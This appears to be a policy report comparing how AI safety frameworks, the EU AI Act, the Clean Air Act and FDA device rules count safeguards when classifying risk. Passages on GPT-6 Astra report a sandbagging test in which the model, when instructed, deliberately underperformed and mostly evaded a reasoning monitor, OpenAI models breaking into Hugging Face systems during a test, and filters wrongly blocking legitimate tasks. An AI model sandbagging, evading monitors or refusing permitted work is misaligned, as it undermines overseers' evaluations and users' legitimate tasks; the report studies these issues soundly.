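Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 under Annex XIII and revise its guidelines to match. The Commission could do this without new legislation, but a broad interpretation might also cover models that perform many tasks in a harmless field, such as weather forecasting. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer but fit the problem better, since the concern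 about ESM3 has little to do with how many tasks it can perform. The Commission would still need evidence of what the model adds to an attacker's abilities, and Article 55 does not currently require EvolutionaryScale to produce it.

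## OpenAI and Anthropic: rating a model before or after its safeguards

AI companies also rate their own models under policies they write, and OpenAI has tried both counting safeguards in the rating and leaving them out. In 2023 it planned to score a model's risk before and after safeguards and use the second score to decide whether it could release the model. In 2025 it switched to rating what a model can do and judging the safeguards separately. Under the newer policy, GPT-6 Astra still had the top rating, Critical, when OpenAI released it, even though the company had found the model's safeguards good enough for release.

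### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score a model twice for each risk, as low, medium, high or critical. For the first score, it would test the model without safeguards, including versions trained specially for the misuse being tested. For the second, it would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place.

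OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the model's score after mitigation was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI still described these rules as current in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025).

A safeguard could therefore lower a model's score. In a hypothetical scorecard from OpenAI, a model's persuasion score falls from medium to low because safeguards make its writing about as persuasive as a low-quality article instead of a typical opinion piece. In another hypothetical scenario, safeguards lower a future model's cyber score from critical to high, which would let OpenAI continue developing the model but not release it.

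This resembles the circular exemption, but OpenAI avoided the circularity by keeping the scores from both before and after mitigation. If the score before mitigation reached "high", the company had to protect the model against theft and could not release it without mitigations, however low the score after mitigation was. If it then removed the mitigations, the second score would rise and OpenAI could no longer release the model. A law would be circular if it used only the score after mitigation to decide which models it covers.

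The way OpenAI measured safeguards was a bigger weakness. Retesting a model with a filter shows whether the filter blocks the requests in that test, which may reveal little about an attacker who tries something else. OpenAI did plan to look for the worst known case, but some safeguards cannot affect a test score. For example, OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted customers might lower its score to medium, even though the model would give the same test answers whoever was allowed to buy it.

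*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early review, welcomed the policy but called it very vague and its critical thresholds too high. It also warned that the policy depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. The score taken after safeguards was especially easy to game, because a company could improve it by training a model to refuse the kind of question in the test.

### Why OpenAI separated capability from safeguards

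OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 dropped the score that models had received after mitigation. OpenAI now rates only capability, at two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

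| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | Risk, before and after mitigation | Capability |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Effect of a good safeguard on the rating | Lowers the second score | None |
| Condition for release | Second score of medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Main test of safeguards | The capability tests again | Separate tests for each safeguard |

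OpenAI measures a model's capability by testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using its strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A separate Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

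A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI therefore still uses residual risk to decide whether it may continue developing or release a model, as it did in 2023, but low residual risk no longer changes the model's rating.

In its list of changes, OpenAI calls the old method of repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed" without explaining the flaw in detail. It adds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The new tests suggest the problem is that capability tests can miss what safeguards do. To assess its monitoring, for instance, OpenAI might measure how quickly it fixes a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) or how many accounts a tester can open without detection, neither of which a biology exam would measure.

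Timing was another reason. OpenAI believed that its models up to then could not have caused severe harm even without safeguards, so the quality of the safeguards had mattered little, but it expected to need them soon. It also said it was removing the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. This is surprising because medium had been the highest score at which it could release a model.

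The separation is less clear for safeguards that remove knowledge. OpenAI lists unlearning and training-data filtering as safeguards, but a test version that never refuses would still lack the knowledge that filtering kept out, so filtering could also lower the capability rating. This is reasonable if an attacker could not easily restore the knowledge, and OpenAI suggests accounting for further training by attackers when it plans to release a model's weights.

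OpenAI also gives some credit for earlier safeguards. A new deployment needs a fresh review only if it might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI treats every frontier model planned for outside release as needing a review, so the relief mainly applies to minor updates. A change such as letting customers fine-tune a model can also make a new review necessary. Like the relief for similar models in the EU's Code of Practice, this avoids repeated work and leaves the safeguards in place.

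Critics of the 2025 version focused on what it left out. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI's policy was to halt further development of a model with such capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) noted that OpenAI had removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the framework. OpenAI answered that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address persuasion through other policies.

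The Decoder highlighted a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. The clause could weaken safeguards for the same reason that the similar clause in Microsoft's policy could. But it does not change the capability rating, so OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing safeguards on a model it still rated High or Critical.

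### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Without waiting for a final rating, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

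Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change. OpenAI wanted to combine monitoring, alignment training and security across a model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. The title refers to an attack during a test, in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's announcement did not propose returning to scoring models after mitigation, and OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra in September.

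A model meets that definition for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which staff gave Astra a widely used browser's source code and a goal, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections. Staff then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

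Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's own experiments and its judgment of what counts as well defended. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although it was more burdensome for the company.

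OpenAI only loosely followed its halt rule during these weeks. Its framework called for a halt until OpenAI specified safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify. But it announced them as measures for Astra and similar models and had not yet revised the framework, so outsiders had no settled standard to check them against.

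### What Astra's safeguards changed

In its announcement *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical but found that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which made the release possible. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added filters and monitored the model for unauthorised actions. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

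They also limited what most customers could do with the model. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates an attack. At first only a group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

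The safeguards did not change the rating. OpenAI noted that its published exploit results came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the default one. If it had rated the default version on the same tests, it might have reported a much lower score for the same underlying model. Under the 2023 policy, OpenAI would have needed a score of medium or lower to release Astra, so the public would have seen a rating of medium instead of Critical.

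Astra's biology tests show how much refusals can affect a model's score. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats a score of 80%, based on experts' answers, as a sign that a model may be High. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher score probably overstates what the model knows, and OpenAI thinks the test may have become too easy to be useful. But using the lower score would have let refusal training make the model look less capable. After this adjustment, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated it High for biology and chemistry.

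Rating a model by its capability also has a weakness, because the model might deliberately perform badly. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had answered wrongly on purpose. These results do not show that Astra would underperform without being told to. Deliberate underperformance matters most for a model near a threshold, where a small drop in score would be enough to avoid the higher rating.

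### Fable and Mythos: one model, two releases

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, sells the same model with two sets of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. Fable is for general use and blocks dangerous tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same way in June.

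Anthropic's main finding about dangerous capability applies to the model that Mythos and Fable share. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic tested Mythos and concluded that "the model" had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. Fable did not receive a lower rating for its stricter biological safeguards.

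Findings about safeguards, by contrast, apply to only one of the two releases. Anthropic reports, for example, that Fable's filters block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it has found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Mythos only approximates the model before safeguards. Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards and elsewhere as having more permissive ones, and it still refuses many malicious requests. A test on Mythos could therefore understate what the weights make possible. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it used to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A regulator that wants to measure risk before safeguards should ask for that version.

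### How a law that counted safeguards would classify the pair

Suppose the shared model has a risk of 100 before safeguards, and the strict class again starts above 40. Fable's filters reduce the risk to 20. Mythos's looser ones reduce it only to 60, but vetting its customers brings it down to 30. (All the figures are invented.)

| What the law counts | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100, in the class | 100, in the class |
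| Filters | 20, outside | 60, in the class |
| Filters and vetting | 20, outside | 30, outside |

If the law counted only filters, the same weights would be in the strict class when Anthropic sold them as Mythos and outside it when Anthropic sold them as Fable. That makes little sense for a duty to protect the weights against theft. Because the weights are identical, Fable's additional safeguards must be outside them, and a thief could copy the weights without those safeguards. The duty would still apply as long as Anthropic sold Mythos. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos and sold only Fable, the duty would end, although losing the weights would be just as dangerous.

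If the law also counted vetting, both releases would leave the class, and Anthropic could then loosen Fable's filters or stop checking Mythos's customers without breaking that law.

The figures also don't show the effect of scale. Fable has far more potential users than Mythos, so a small risk from each user could add up to more than the total risk from a few vetted organisations. A regulator would need to know how many people use each release and repeat the calculation as the numbers changed. It would also need to decide how to treat Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in software and suggests repairs. Claude Security runs on Mythos, but any customer of Anthropic's enterprise service can use it.

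The EU avoids these questions by treating all development from one large training run as a single model. A regulator that classified the shared model could still set different safeguards for the two releases, because the public and vetted laboratories pose different dangers.

### Ratings that a company can rewrite

OpenAI and Anthropic both don't let safeguards lower a model's capability rating, which suggests that a legislature could do the same. But a company's rating is much less secure than a legal designation. OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, and under the company's framework, only its board can reverse the decision. The company can also redefine the levels.

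OpenAI changed its definitions of Critical in 2025, making the level easier to reach in one way for cybersecurity and harder in one way for biology. In 2023, a model could reach Critical for cybersecurity by being able to find and exploit flaws in all software projects. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". For biology, the 2023 definition included a model that could enable anyone to make a known weapon. The 2025 definition leaves this out, so such a model would be only High unless it met another test for Critical. Both changes could affect which safeguards a model needs, although neither depended on safeguards.

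No regulator enforces OpenAI's "Critical" level or Anthropic's "CB-1" label. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its duties under California's transparency law and the EU Code of Practice. If OpenAI renamed Astra's level, the model's class under the EU AI Act would stay the same, because it depends on the Act's own test.

The companies therefore have less to gain from a low rating than if it exempted them from a law. A high rating still burdens them, however. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and the stricter controls delayed its research. It accepted these burdens under a policy it could amend. If a high rating also brought legal duties and fines, OpenAI would have a stronger reason to argue that the rating should take its filters into account.

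## The US Clean Air Act: limits that lower a factory's class

American factories have long had the same incentive that AI companies would have if a low rating freed them from legal duties. The US Clean Air Act puts factories that emit toxic chemicals in a strict class or a lenient one, and a factory can move to the lenient class by using pollution controls. The controls count only if the factory is legally required to keep using them, so it cannot switch them off after leaving the strict class. But its new limit can be much looser than the standard it escapes, and the government has changed its position on that gap several times since 1995.

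### Which factories are "major sources"

Section 112 of the Act covers hazardous air pollutants such as benzene, asbestos and mercury compounds. The statute, as published on govinfo, defines a "major source" as a site that "emits or has the potential to emit considering controls" at least 10 tons a year of one such pollutant, or 25 tons of any combination. Any other factory that emits these pollutants is an "area source".

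Major sources must achieve the greatest reduction in emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers achievable, taking cost into account. For existing plants in a large industry, the standard must at least match the average performance of the best 12%. Area sources face looser standards, which can rely on generally available technology and typically cover fewer pollutants, according to the EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2023), a proposal to tighten the rules. In some industries, area sources have no federal standard at all.

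A plant's potential to emit is the most pollution it could release. If a plant runs one shift a day but could run three, the EPA assumes three, unless the plant accepts an enforceable limit on its hours. The agency likewise counts pollution control equipment and limits on materials only if they are enforceable. A plant whose enforceable limits keep it below the major source thresholds is a "synthetic minor" source.

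The words "considering controls" therefore make a factory's class depend on its emissions after safeguards, the equivalent of residual risk. After Congress amended the Act in 1977, the EPA tried the opposite approach in a related programme, defining a plant's potential emissions as if its scrubbers and filters did not exist. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this definition in 1979, as it recalled in *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995). When Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990, it told the EPA to consider controls, so the agency could no longer avoid the circularity in the simplest way, by classifying factories by their risk before safeguards.

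### Which controls count

Congress did not specify which controls it meant. In 1994 the EPA decided to count a control only if it was "federally enforceable", meaning that the agency and private citizens could both enforce it under federal law. A state's limit could count, but generally only if the state imposed it through a programme the EPA had approved. Two industry groups, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute, argued in *National Mining Association* that the EPA was ignoring state and local limits that worked.

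Both sides agreed that "controls" meant government restrictions, not practices an owner adopts voluntarily. The industry groups also conceded that a control had to be effective. The D.C. Circuit added that the EPA did not have to count controls that were "only chimeras" and would probably break the law if it did.

But the court ruled against the agency on who must be able to enforce a control. The EPA had argued that evaluating every state's programme would be a burden and that enforcement should be uniform across the country. The court accepted these aims as legitimate but found that the EPA had not explained why it should disregard a state limit that was "unquestionably effective". It sent the rule back to the EPA for a better explanation. Two months later the D.C. Circuit (1995) relied on this decision to strike down a similar requirement in other EPA rules.

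The EPA has since accepted state limits that are enforceable both legally and in practice. According to the EPA, a limit is enforceable in practice only if the permit specifies the limit, the equipment it covers, the period over which it applies, and how compliance will be checked, including monitoring, records and reports. For example, a permit might allow a coating line to use no more than 9 tons of toluene a year and require the owner to record every purchase.

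Because such a limit is binding, it avoids both of the ways an exemption for safeguards defeats itself. The permit requires the plant to keep the control even after it leaves the strict class. The plant must also continue monitoring, because the limit would not count without it. If the plant breaks the limit and its actual emissions reach the threshold, it becomes a major source again, and the EPA can penalise it for failing to meet the standards for that class.

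If a rule for AI also excluded voluntary controls, a company that ran excellent filters only to protect its reputation would get no credit for them until it accepted a legal duty to keep them running.

### How far emissions could rise

Even a binding condition can leave some of the circularity in place. Suppose a plant could emit 30 tons of benzene a year without controls. That makes it a major source, so it installs the equipment that the standard for its industry requires, and its emissions fall to 1 ton a year. The owner then points out that this is far below the 10-ton threshold for a major source and asks to leave that class, even though the class's standard caused the reduction.

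The plant can leave the stricter class with any limit below 10 tons a year, even though it now emits only 1 ton. In a similar example from the EPA, a plant that emits 1 ton under the strict standard obtains a permit for 9.9 tons. With the same permit, the benzene plant could lawfully emit 9.9 tons a year instead of 1, if no area source standard or state rule required lower emissions. Its equipment would have to remove only 67% of the pollution instead of 97%, which might save much fuel or filter material. For a mixture of pollutants, the permit could allow up to 24.9 tons.

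Every plant in the industry could do the same. If there were 50, their combined emissions could rise from 50 tons to 495.

This is still much better than an unconditional exemption, which would allow each plant to return to 30 tons. In the invented AI example, where the strict class starts above a risk of 40, such a condition would let a model's risk rise from 20 to 40, but not to 100. To prevent any increase, the condition would have to require the same performance as the duty it replaces.

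The thresholds sort plants by size, so Congress's decision to put plants that emit 9.9 tons in the lenient class does not mean that amount is safe. The EPA notes that these pollutants can harm health at levels well below the thresholds, sometimes in very small quantities.

### "Once in, always in"

In May 1995 an EPA official, John Seitz, sent the agency's regional offices a memorandum that prevented this increase. A plant could become an area source at any time until the first date on which it had to comply with a strict standard. If it was still a major source on that date, it had to follow that standard permanently, even if its emissions later fell below 10 tons. This became known as the "once in, always in" policy. The memorandum explained that the policy "ensures that MACT emissions reductions are permanent". (MACT stands for maximum achievable control technology, the basis of the strict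 standards.)

The policy did give some credit for controls. If complying with one strict standard brought a plant's emissions below the thresholds, the EPA would not treat the plant as a major source when a second standard came into force. This credit was not circular, because the plant still had to obey the first standard and so had to keep the equipment that had lowered its emissions.

The policy's weakness was that it depended on a date. Suppose two identical plants could each emit 30 tons. A month before the deadline, one accepts a limit of 9.9 tons and never has to meet the strict standard. The other misses the deadline, installs the required equipment and emits 1 ton. If it asks for the same limit a month later, the EPA refuses, even though this plant is much cleaner. Industry commenters called the cut-off arbitrary and pointed out that the Act defines a major source by the amount it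 emits, with no mention of time.

They also argued that the policy discouraged plants from cutting pollution further. A plant that still emitted 12 tons after meeting the standard would gain nothing under section 112 by cutting to 9.9 unless the rule let it leave the class. This is a good argument for plants just above the threshold, but letting plants leave also encourages those far below it to pollute more. The plant at 12 tons would cut 2.1 tons to leave, while a plant at 1 ton could add 8.9 and stay below the threshold. It would take cuts from more than four plants at 12 tons to offset that increase.

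### The reversal and the attempts to repair it

In 2007 the EPA proposed to replace the policy, but it never finalized the replacement. On 25 January 2018 it withdrew the policy in another memorandum, signed by William Wehrum, the head of its air office, because it had concluded that the policy contradicted the plain language of the Act. The EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) then made this position a regulation, under which a major source can become an area source at any time by limiting its emissions.

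The plain-language argument is strong on timing, because the definition of a major source sets no deadline for leaving the class. But the argument leaves open how strict a limit must be to count as a control, and the agency took up that question in 2023 under a new administration.

The 2023 proposal would still let a plant leave the strict standard at any time, but with conditions. The plant would have to keep the controls that standard required, use controls that a particular standard prescribed for plants that leave, or satisfy its permitting authority that other controls would hold emissions at the old level. The limits would also have to be federally enforceable. The EPA based these conditions on the word "controls" and on the court's insistence that controls be effective. In its view, a limit was not an effective control if it allowed more emissions than the standard it replaced.

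In comments on the EPA's earlier proposals, opponents of such conditions had already argued that the agency could not stop an area source from increasing its emissions unless it first wrote a standard for that kind of source. Other commenters had wanted to restrict reclassification to plants that had cut emissions by preventing pollution or removing equipment. A factory that has redesigned its process to avoid a toxic solvent is less likely to return to its earlier emissions than one that can turn down a scrubber. Restricting reclassification in this way resembles giving an AI model credit for filtered training data but not for an output filter.

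The EPA did not finalise these general conditions. Its *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) said they needed more study and adopted a narrower rule for seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including mercury and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). In 1990, Congress had told the EPA to ensure that sources responsible for at least 90% of each pollutant's emissions were subject to strict standards. Under the 2024 rule, a plant covered by a standard used to reach that 90% could still become an area source, but it had to keep meeting that standard.

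One commenter objected that the EPA had to meet the 90% requirement only once. The EPA answered that Congress could not have told it to put these plants under strict standards and also intended to let them avoid those standards by reclassifying. This is a legal version of the argument against circular exemptions. The agency's solution let a plant change its class but required it to keep its most important safeguards.

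In 2025 Congress cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which allows it to overturn a recent regulation by a resolution that the president signs. The EPA may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorises it. The resolution did not amend section 112, so the 90% requirement that the EPA wrote the rule to protect is still in the statute.

Each policy would have affected the benzene plant as follows, assuming that the plant was still a major source on the first compliance date and that no state or area source rule was stricter.

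| Policy | Most the plant could lawfully emit after asking to leave |
|---|---|
| "Once in, always in" (1995) | 1 ton |
| Withdrawal (2018) and new rule (2020) | 9.9 tons |
| Proposed conditions (2023, not adopted) | About 1 ton |
| Rule for seven pollutants (2024) | 1 ton if its standard was one of those used to reach the 90%, otherwise 9.9 tons |
| After Congress's disapproval (2025) | 9.9 tons |

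A factory owner who planned new equipment in 2017 would have seen the rules change three times by the end of 2025, counting the 2018 memorandum and the 2020 regulation as one change. If the 2024 rule never applied to the plant, the owner would have seen only one change.

### What plants did with the new freedom

There is little evidence of the policy's results. Two commenters on the 2023 proposal, citing the proposal's own figure, noted that only 200 facilities had reclassified since the EPA changed its policy. One added that a plant does not automatically turn down its controls when it leaves the strict class. That is plausible, because some equipment is hard to adjust and a state permit or company policy may prevent it.

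Critics expected more plants to leave. One commenter pointed to an EPA analysis of which plants were likely to save money by escaping the strict standards. The commenter read it as showing that hundreds of the plants that could be eligible were in the industries the agency had relied on to reach 90% for the seven pollutants.

Neither figure shows what happened to emissions. If 200 plants each went from 1 ton a year to 9.9, they would add 1,780 tons a year, but if they had already changed their processes and stayed at 1 ton, they would add nothing. To find out, someone would have to compare each plant's emissions before and after it reclassified with the level the old standard would have required. The count of plants may also be too low if it relied on their reports, because the EPA found that some had reclassified without sending the required electronic notification. The EPA proposed that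 a reclassification take effect only once the plant has sent that notification.

The EPA replied that the number of departures was irrelevant to the 90% requirement, because Congress had told it to assure an outcome and not to wait for evidence of abuse. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it did not settle the factual dispute. The episode shows that companies will use an exit when the law offers one, but not how many of them weakened their controls afterwards.

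### What a synthetic minor source gains

A plant has reasons to leave the major-source class even if it never increases its emissions. According to the D.C. Circuit in 1995, major sources, unlike area sources, needed operating permits with extensive monitoring, reporting and record-keeping, and had to meet strict emission limits when they built or modified equipment.

Leaving the major-source class also protects a plant from later, tighter standards for that class. Within eight years of setting a strict standard, the EPA must review the remaining risk and decide whether the public needs more protection. It must also review the available technology at least every eight years. If better equipment later made 0.5 tons achievable, the agency could require major sources to meet that limit, while a synthetic minor source would keep its old one. The EPA must also do the technology review for area-source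 standards, but it need not review the remaining risk for those based on generally available technology.

The plant still has the duties that make its limit credible. It must stay below the limit, carry out the monitoring its permit requires, keep records of why it is not a major source, notify the EPA within 15 days of reclassifying, and obey any standard for area sources in its industry. It loses the advantages of its lower class if its emissions, or its potential to emit, return to the level of a major source.

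The conditions proposed in 2023 would have left most of this relief in place while removing the chance to pollute more. A plant held to 1 ton could still have escaped some paperwork and future reviews, which suggests that a regulator can reward a safeguard without letting it weaken. However, the plant's controls would slowly fall behind those of its competitors. That might be tolerable for a scrubber, which, if maintained, removes benzene as well in its tenth year as in its first. But a filter on an AI model can become obsolete in weeks if users find a way around it and share the method.

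### Why tons are easier to verify than safety

The Clean Air Act can rely on binding conditions partly because the class and the limit are measured in the same unit. A plant leaves the strict class by emitting less than 10 tons a year, and an inspector can check whether it did. For example, a factory that had none of a solvent in stock and bought 9 tons during the year cannot have released 10 tons of it. Limits on operating hours or materials are even easier to check, because the evidence is in timesheets and invoices.

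Emissions are sometimes hard to measure because some pollution leaks from valves and open doors instead of leaving through a chimney, and the owner may have to estimate it. The D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA to count these leaks. It also allowed the agency to add up all the emissions from one site under common control, so a company cannot escape the strict class by describing one large factory as several small ones. A ton of one pollutant may do far more harm than a ton of another, so the Act lets the EPA set lower thresholds for especially potent pollutants.

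But a test predicts a scrubber's performance better than an AI filter's, because attackers, unlike chemicals, adapt. A scrubber that removes 97% of the benzene in a properly conducted test will remove about the same share tomorrow under the same conditions. An AI filter that blocks 97% of the dangerous requests in a test may block far fewer of the requests a determined attacker would send, and a single success could cause most of the harm.

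A regulator could still write enforceable conditions for an AI model. It could require the provider to keep a filter running, to reach a set score on an agreed monthly test, or to sell the model to no more than 200 vetted customers. An inspector could check all three, but only the customer limit resembles a limit on solvent, because it restricts how much the model can be used. Meeting the other two would show that the provider had kept its safeguard, but not that the risk had stayed below the threshold.

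## Medical devices and cars: which safeguards count towards the class

Medical devices and cars have no measure of danger as simple as a factory's tons of emissions, so someone has to judge how well a safeguard works before counting it towards the class. US law lets safeguards move a medical device into a class with lighter rules, but those rules then require the safeguards. Under the car industry's main safety standard, only safeguards outside the system being rated count.

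### How US law sorts medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* divides devices into three classes based on which controls are enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective.

| Class | What gives reasonable assurance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | General controls, such as rules on records and reports, which apply to devices of every class | An eye chart |
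| II | General controls plus special controls written for that type of device | Software that looks for eye disease in photographs |
| III | Nobody has enough information to show that those controls would suffice, and the device supports life, is important to health or may pose an unreasonable risk | A new type of device that FDA has not yet classified |

Special controls can include performance standards, patient registries and surveillance after sale. A class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must prove that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices need only a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), which compares the device with one already on the market.

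The class therefore depends partly on how much people know about controlling a device's risks. A fairly harmless device can be in class III because it is new. As FDA (2014) explains, a device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically. It stays there until FDA reclassifies it or finds it substantially equivalent to an existing device.

A company with a new type of device can ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo. If it proposes class II, it must draft the special controls and explain how they would make the device safe and effective. FDA has 120 days to decide. It may decline if the device poses more than a low to moderate risk, or if general controls are inadequate and nobody can devise special controls that would work.

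FDA can also move a type of device down after years in the strict class. In March 2026, it moved electrical impedance spectrometers and optical devices for detecting melanoma from class III to class II with special controls (FDA, 2026). When FDA reclassifies a device on new information, the statute lets it delay the move until a performance standard for the device takes effect, so the safeguard can become binding before the device enters the lighter class.

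### IDx-DR: an AI system in class II

In 2018 FDA used the De Novo procedure for IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease, without a specialist's help. FDA received the request on 12 January and granted it on 11 April.

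Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces FDA's decision summary, describes a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the software found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. Both figures beat the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The software missed 25 people with the disease, but none at the more advanced stages.

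FDA matched each risk of this type of device with measures to reduce it.

| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| A false alarm leads to unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing, software testing and hazard analysis, and a protocol for technical changes |
| A missed case delays treatment | The same measures, plus warnings and instructions on the label |
| The operator takes unusable photographs | Labelling, training, and tests of how well the training works |

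These measures became the special controls. The manufacturer must test how accurately the software detects disease under realistic conditions and report the margin of error. It must train operators, and the label must warn that patients still need follow-up care. It must also write a protocol that defines when a technical change is large enough that it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx-DR's protocol, the company must obtain a new 510(k) for a change of that size before it may sell the altered version.

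### Why the safeguards survive the move to class II

eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, the government's online text of the rules, shows that the same regulation puts this type of software in class II and lists the special controls. FDA kept IDx-DR out of class III, but the class it chose still requires operator training.

Suppose a second company develops similar software but offers no operator training. Its software could not join IDx-DR in class II, because it would not meet the conditions for that classification. It would stay in class III, where new devices start, and would need premarket approval. If the company sold it without approval, the software would legally be "adulterated". The statute does not specify what happens when a device fails to meet a special control, but this result follows naturally from starting every new device in class III. IDx-DR's manufacturer would have a similar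 problem if it stopped training operators.

A company that does meet the controls has a much easier route. In its order for ContaCT, another software product, FDA explains that makers of substantially equivalent devices don't need a De Novo request or premarket approval, and can use the 510(k) process when they need clearance. A competitor to IDx-DR used this process under the same regulation, according to FDA's August 2020 letter, which Innolitics' *EyeArt* reproduces.

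Under a rule like FDA's, an AI model with good filters could enter a less strictly regulated class, but that class would require the filters. Similarly, a synthetic minor source under the Clean Air Act has to keep its controls.

### Weaknesses of the device rules

The special controls for retinal software require the manufacturer to measure accuracy, but set no minimum. The 85% target applied to IDx-DR's own trial and is not in the regulation. A later device must instead be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as that device and raises no different questions of safety.

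This comparison could let standards slip gradually. IDx-DR found 87.4% of cases, with a margin of error from 81.9% to 92.9%. A rival that found 85% might seem equivalent, and a third device that found 83% might then seem equivalent to the rival. The FDA can prevent this by demanding better data or rejecting a comparison, but the regulation sets no minimum detection rate.

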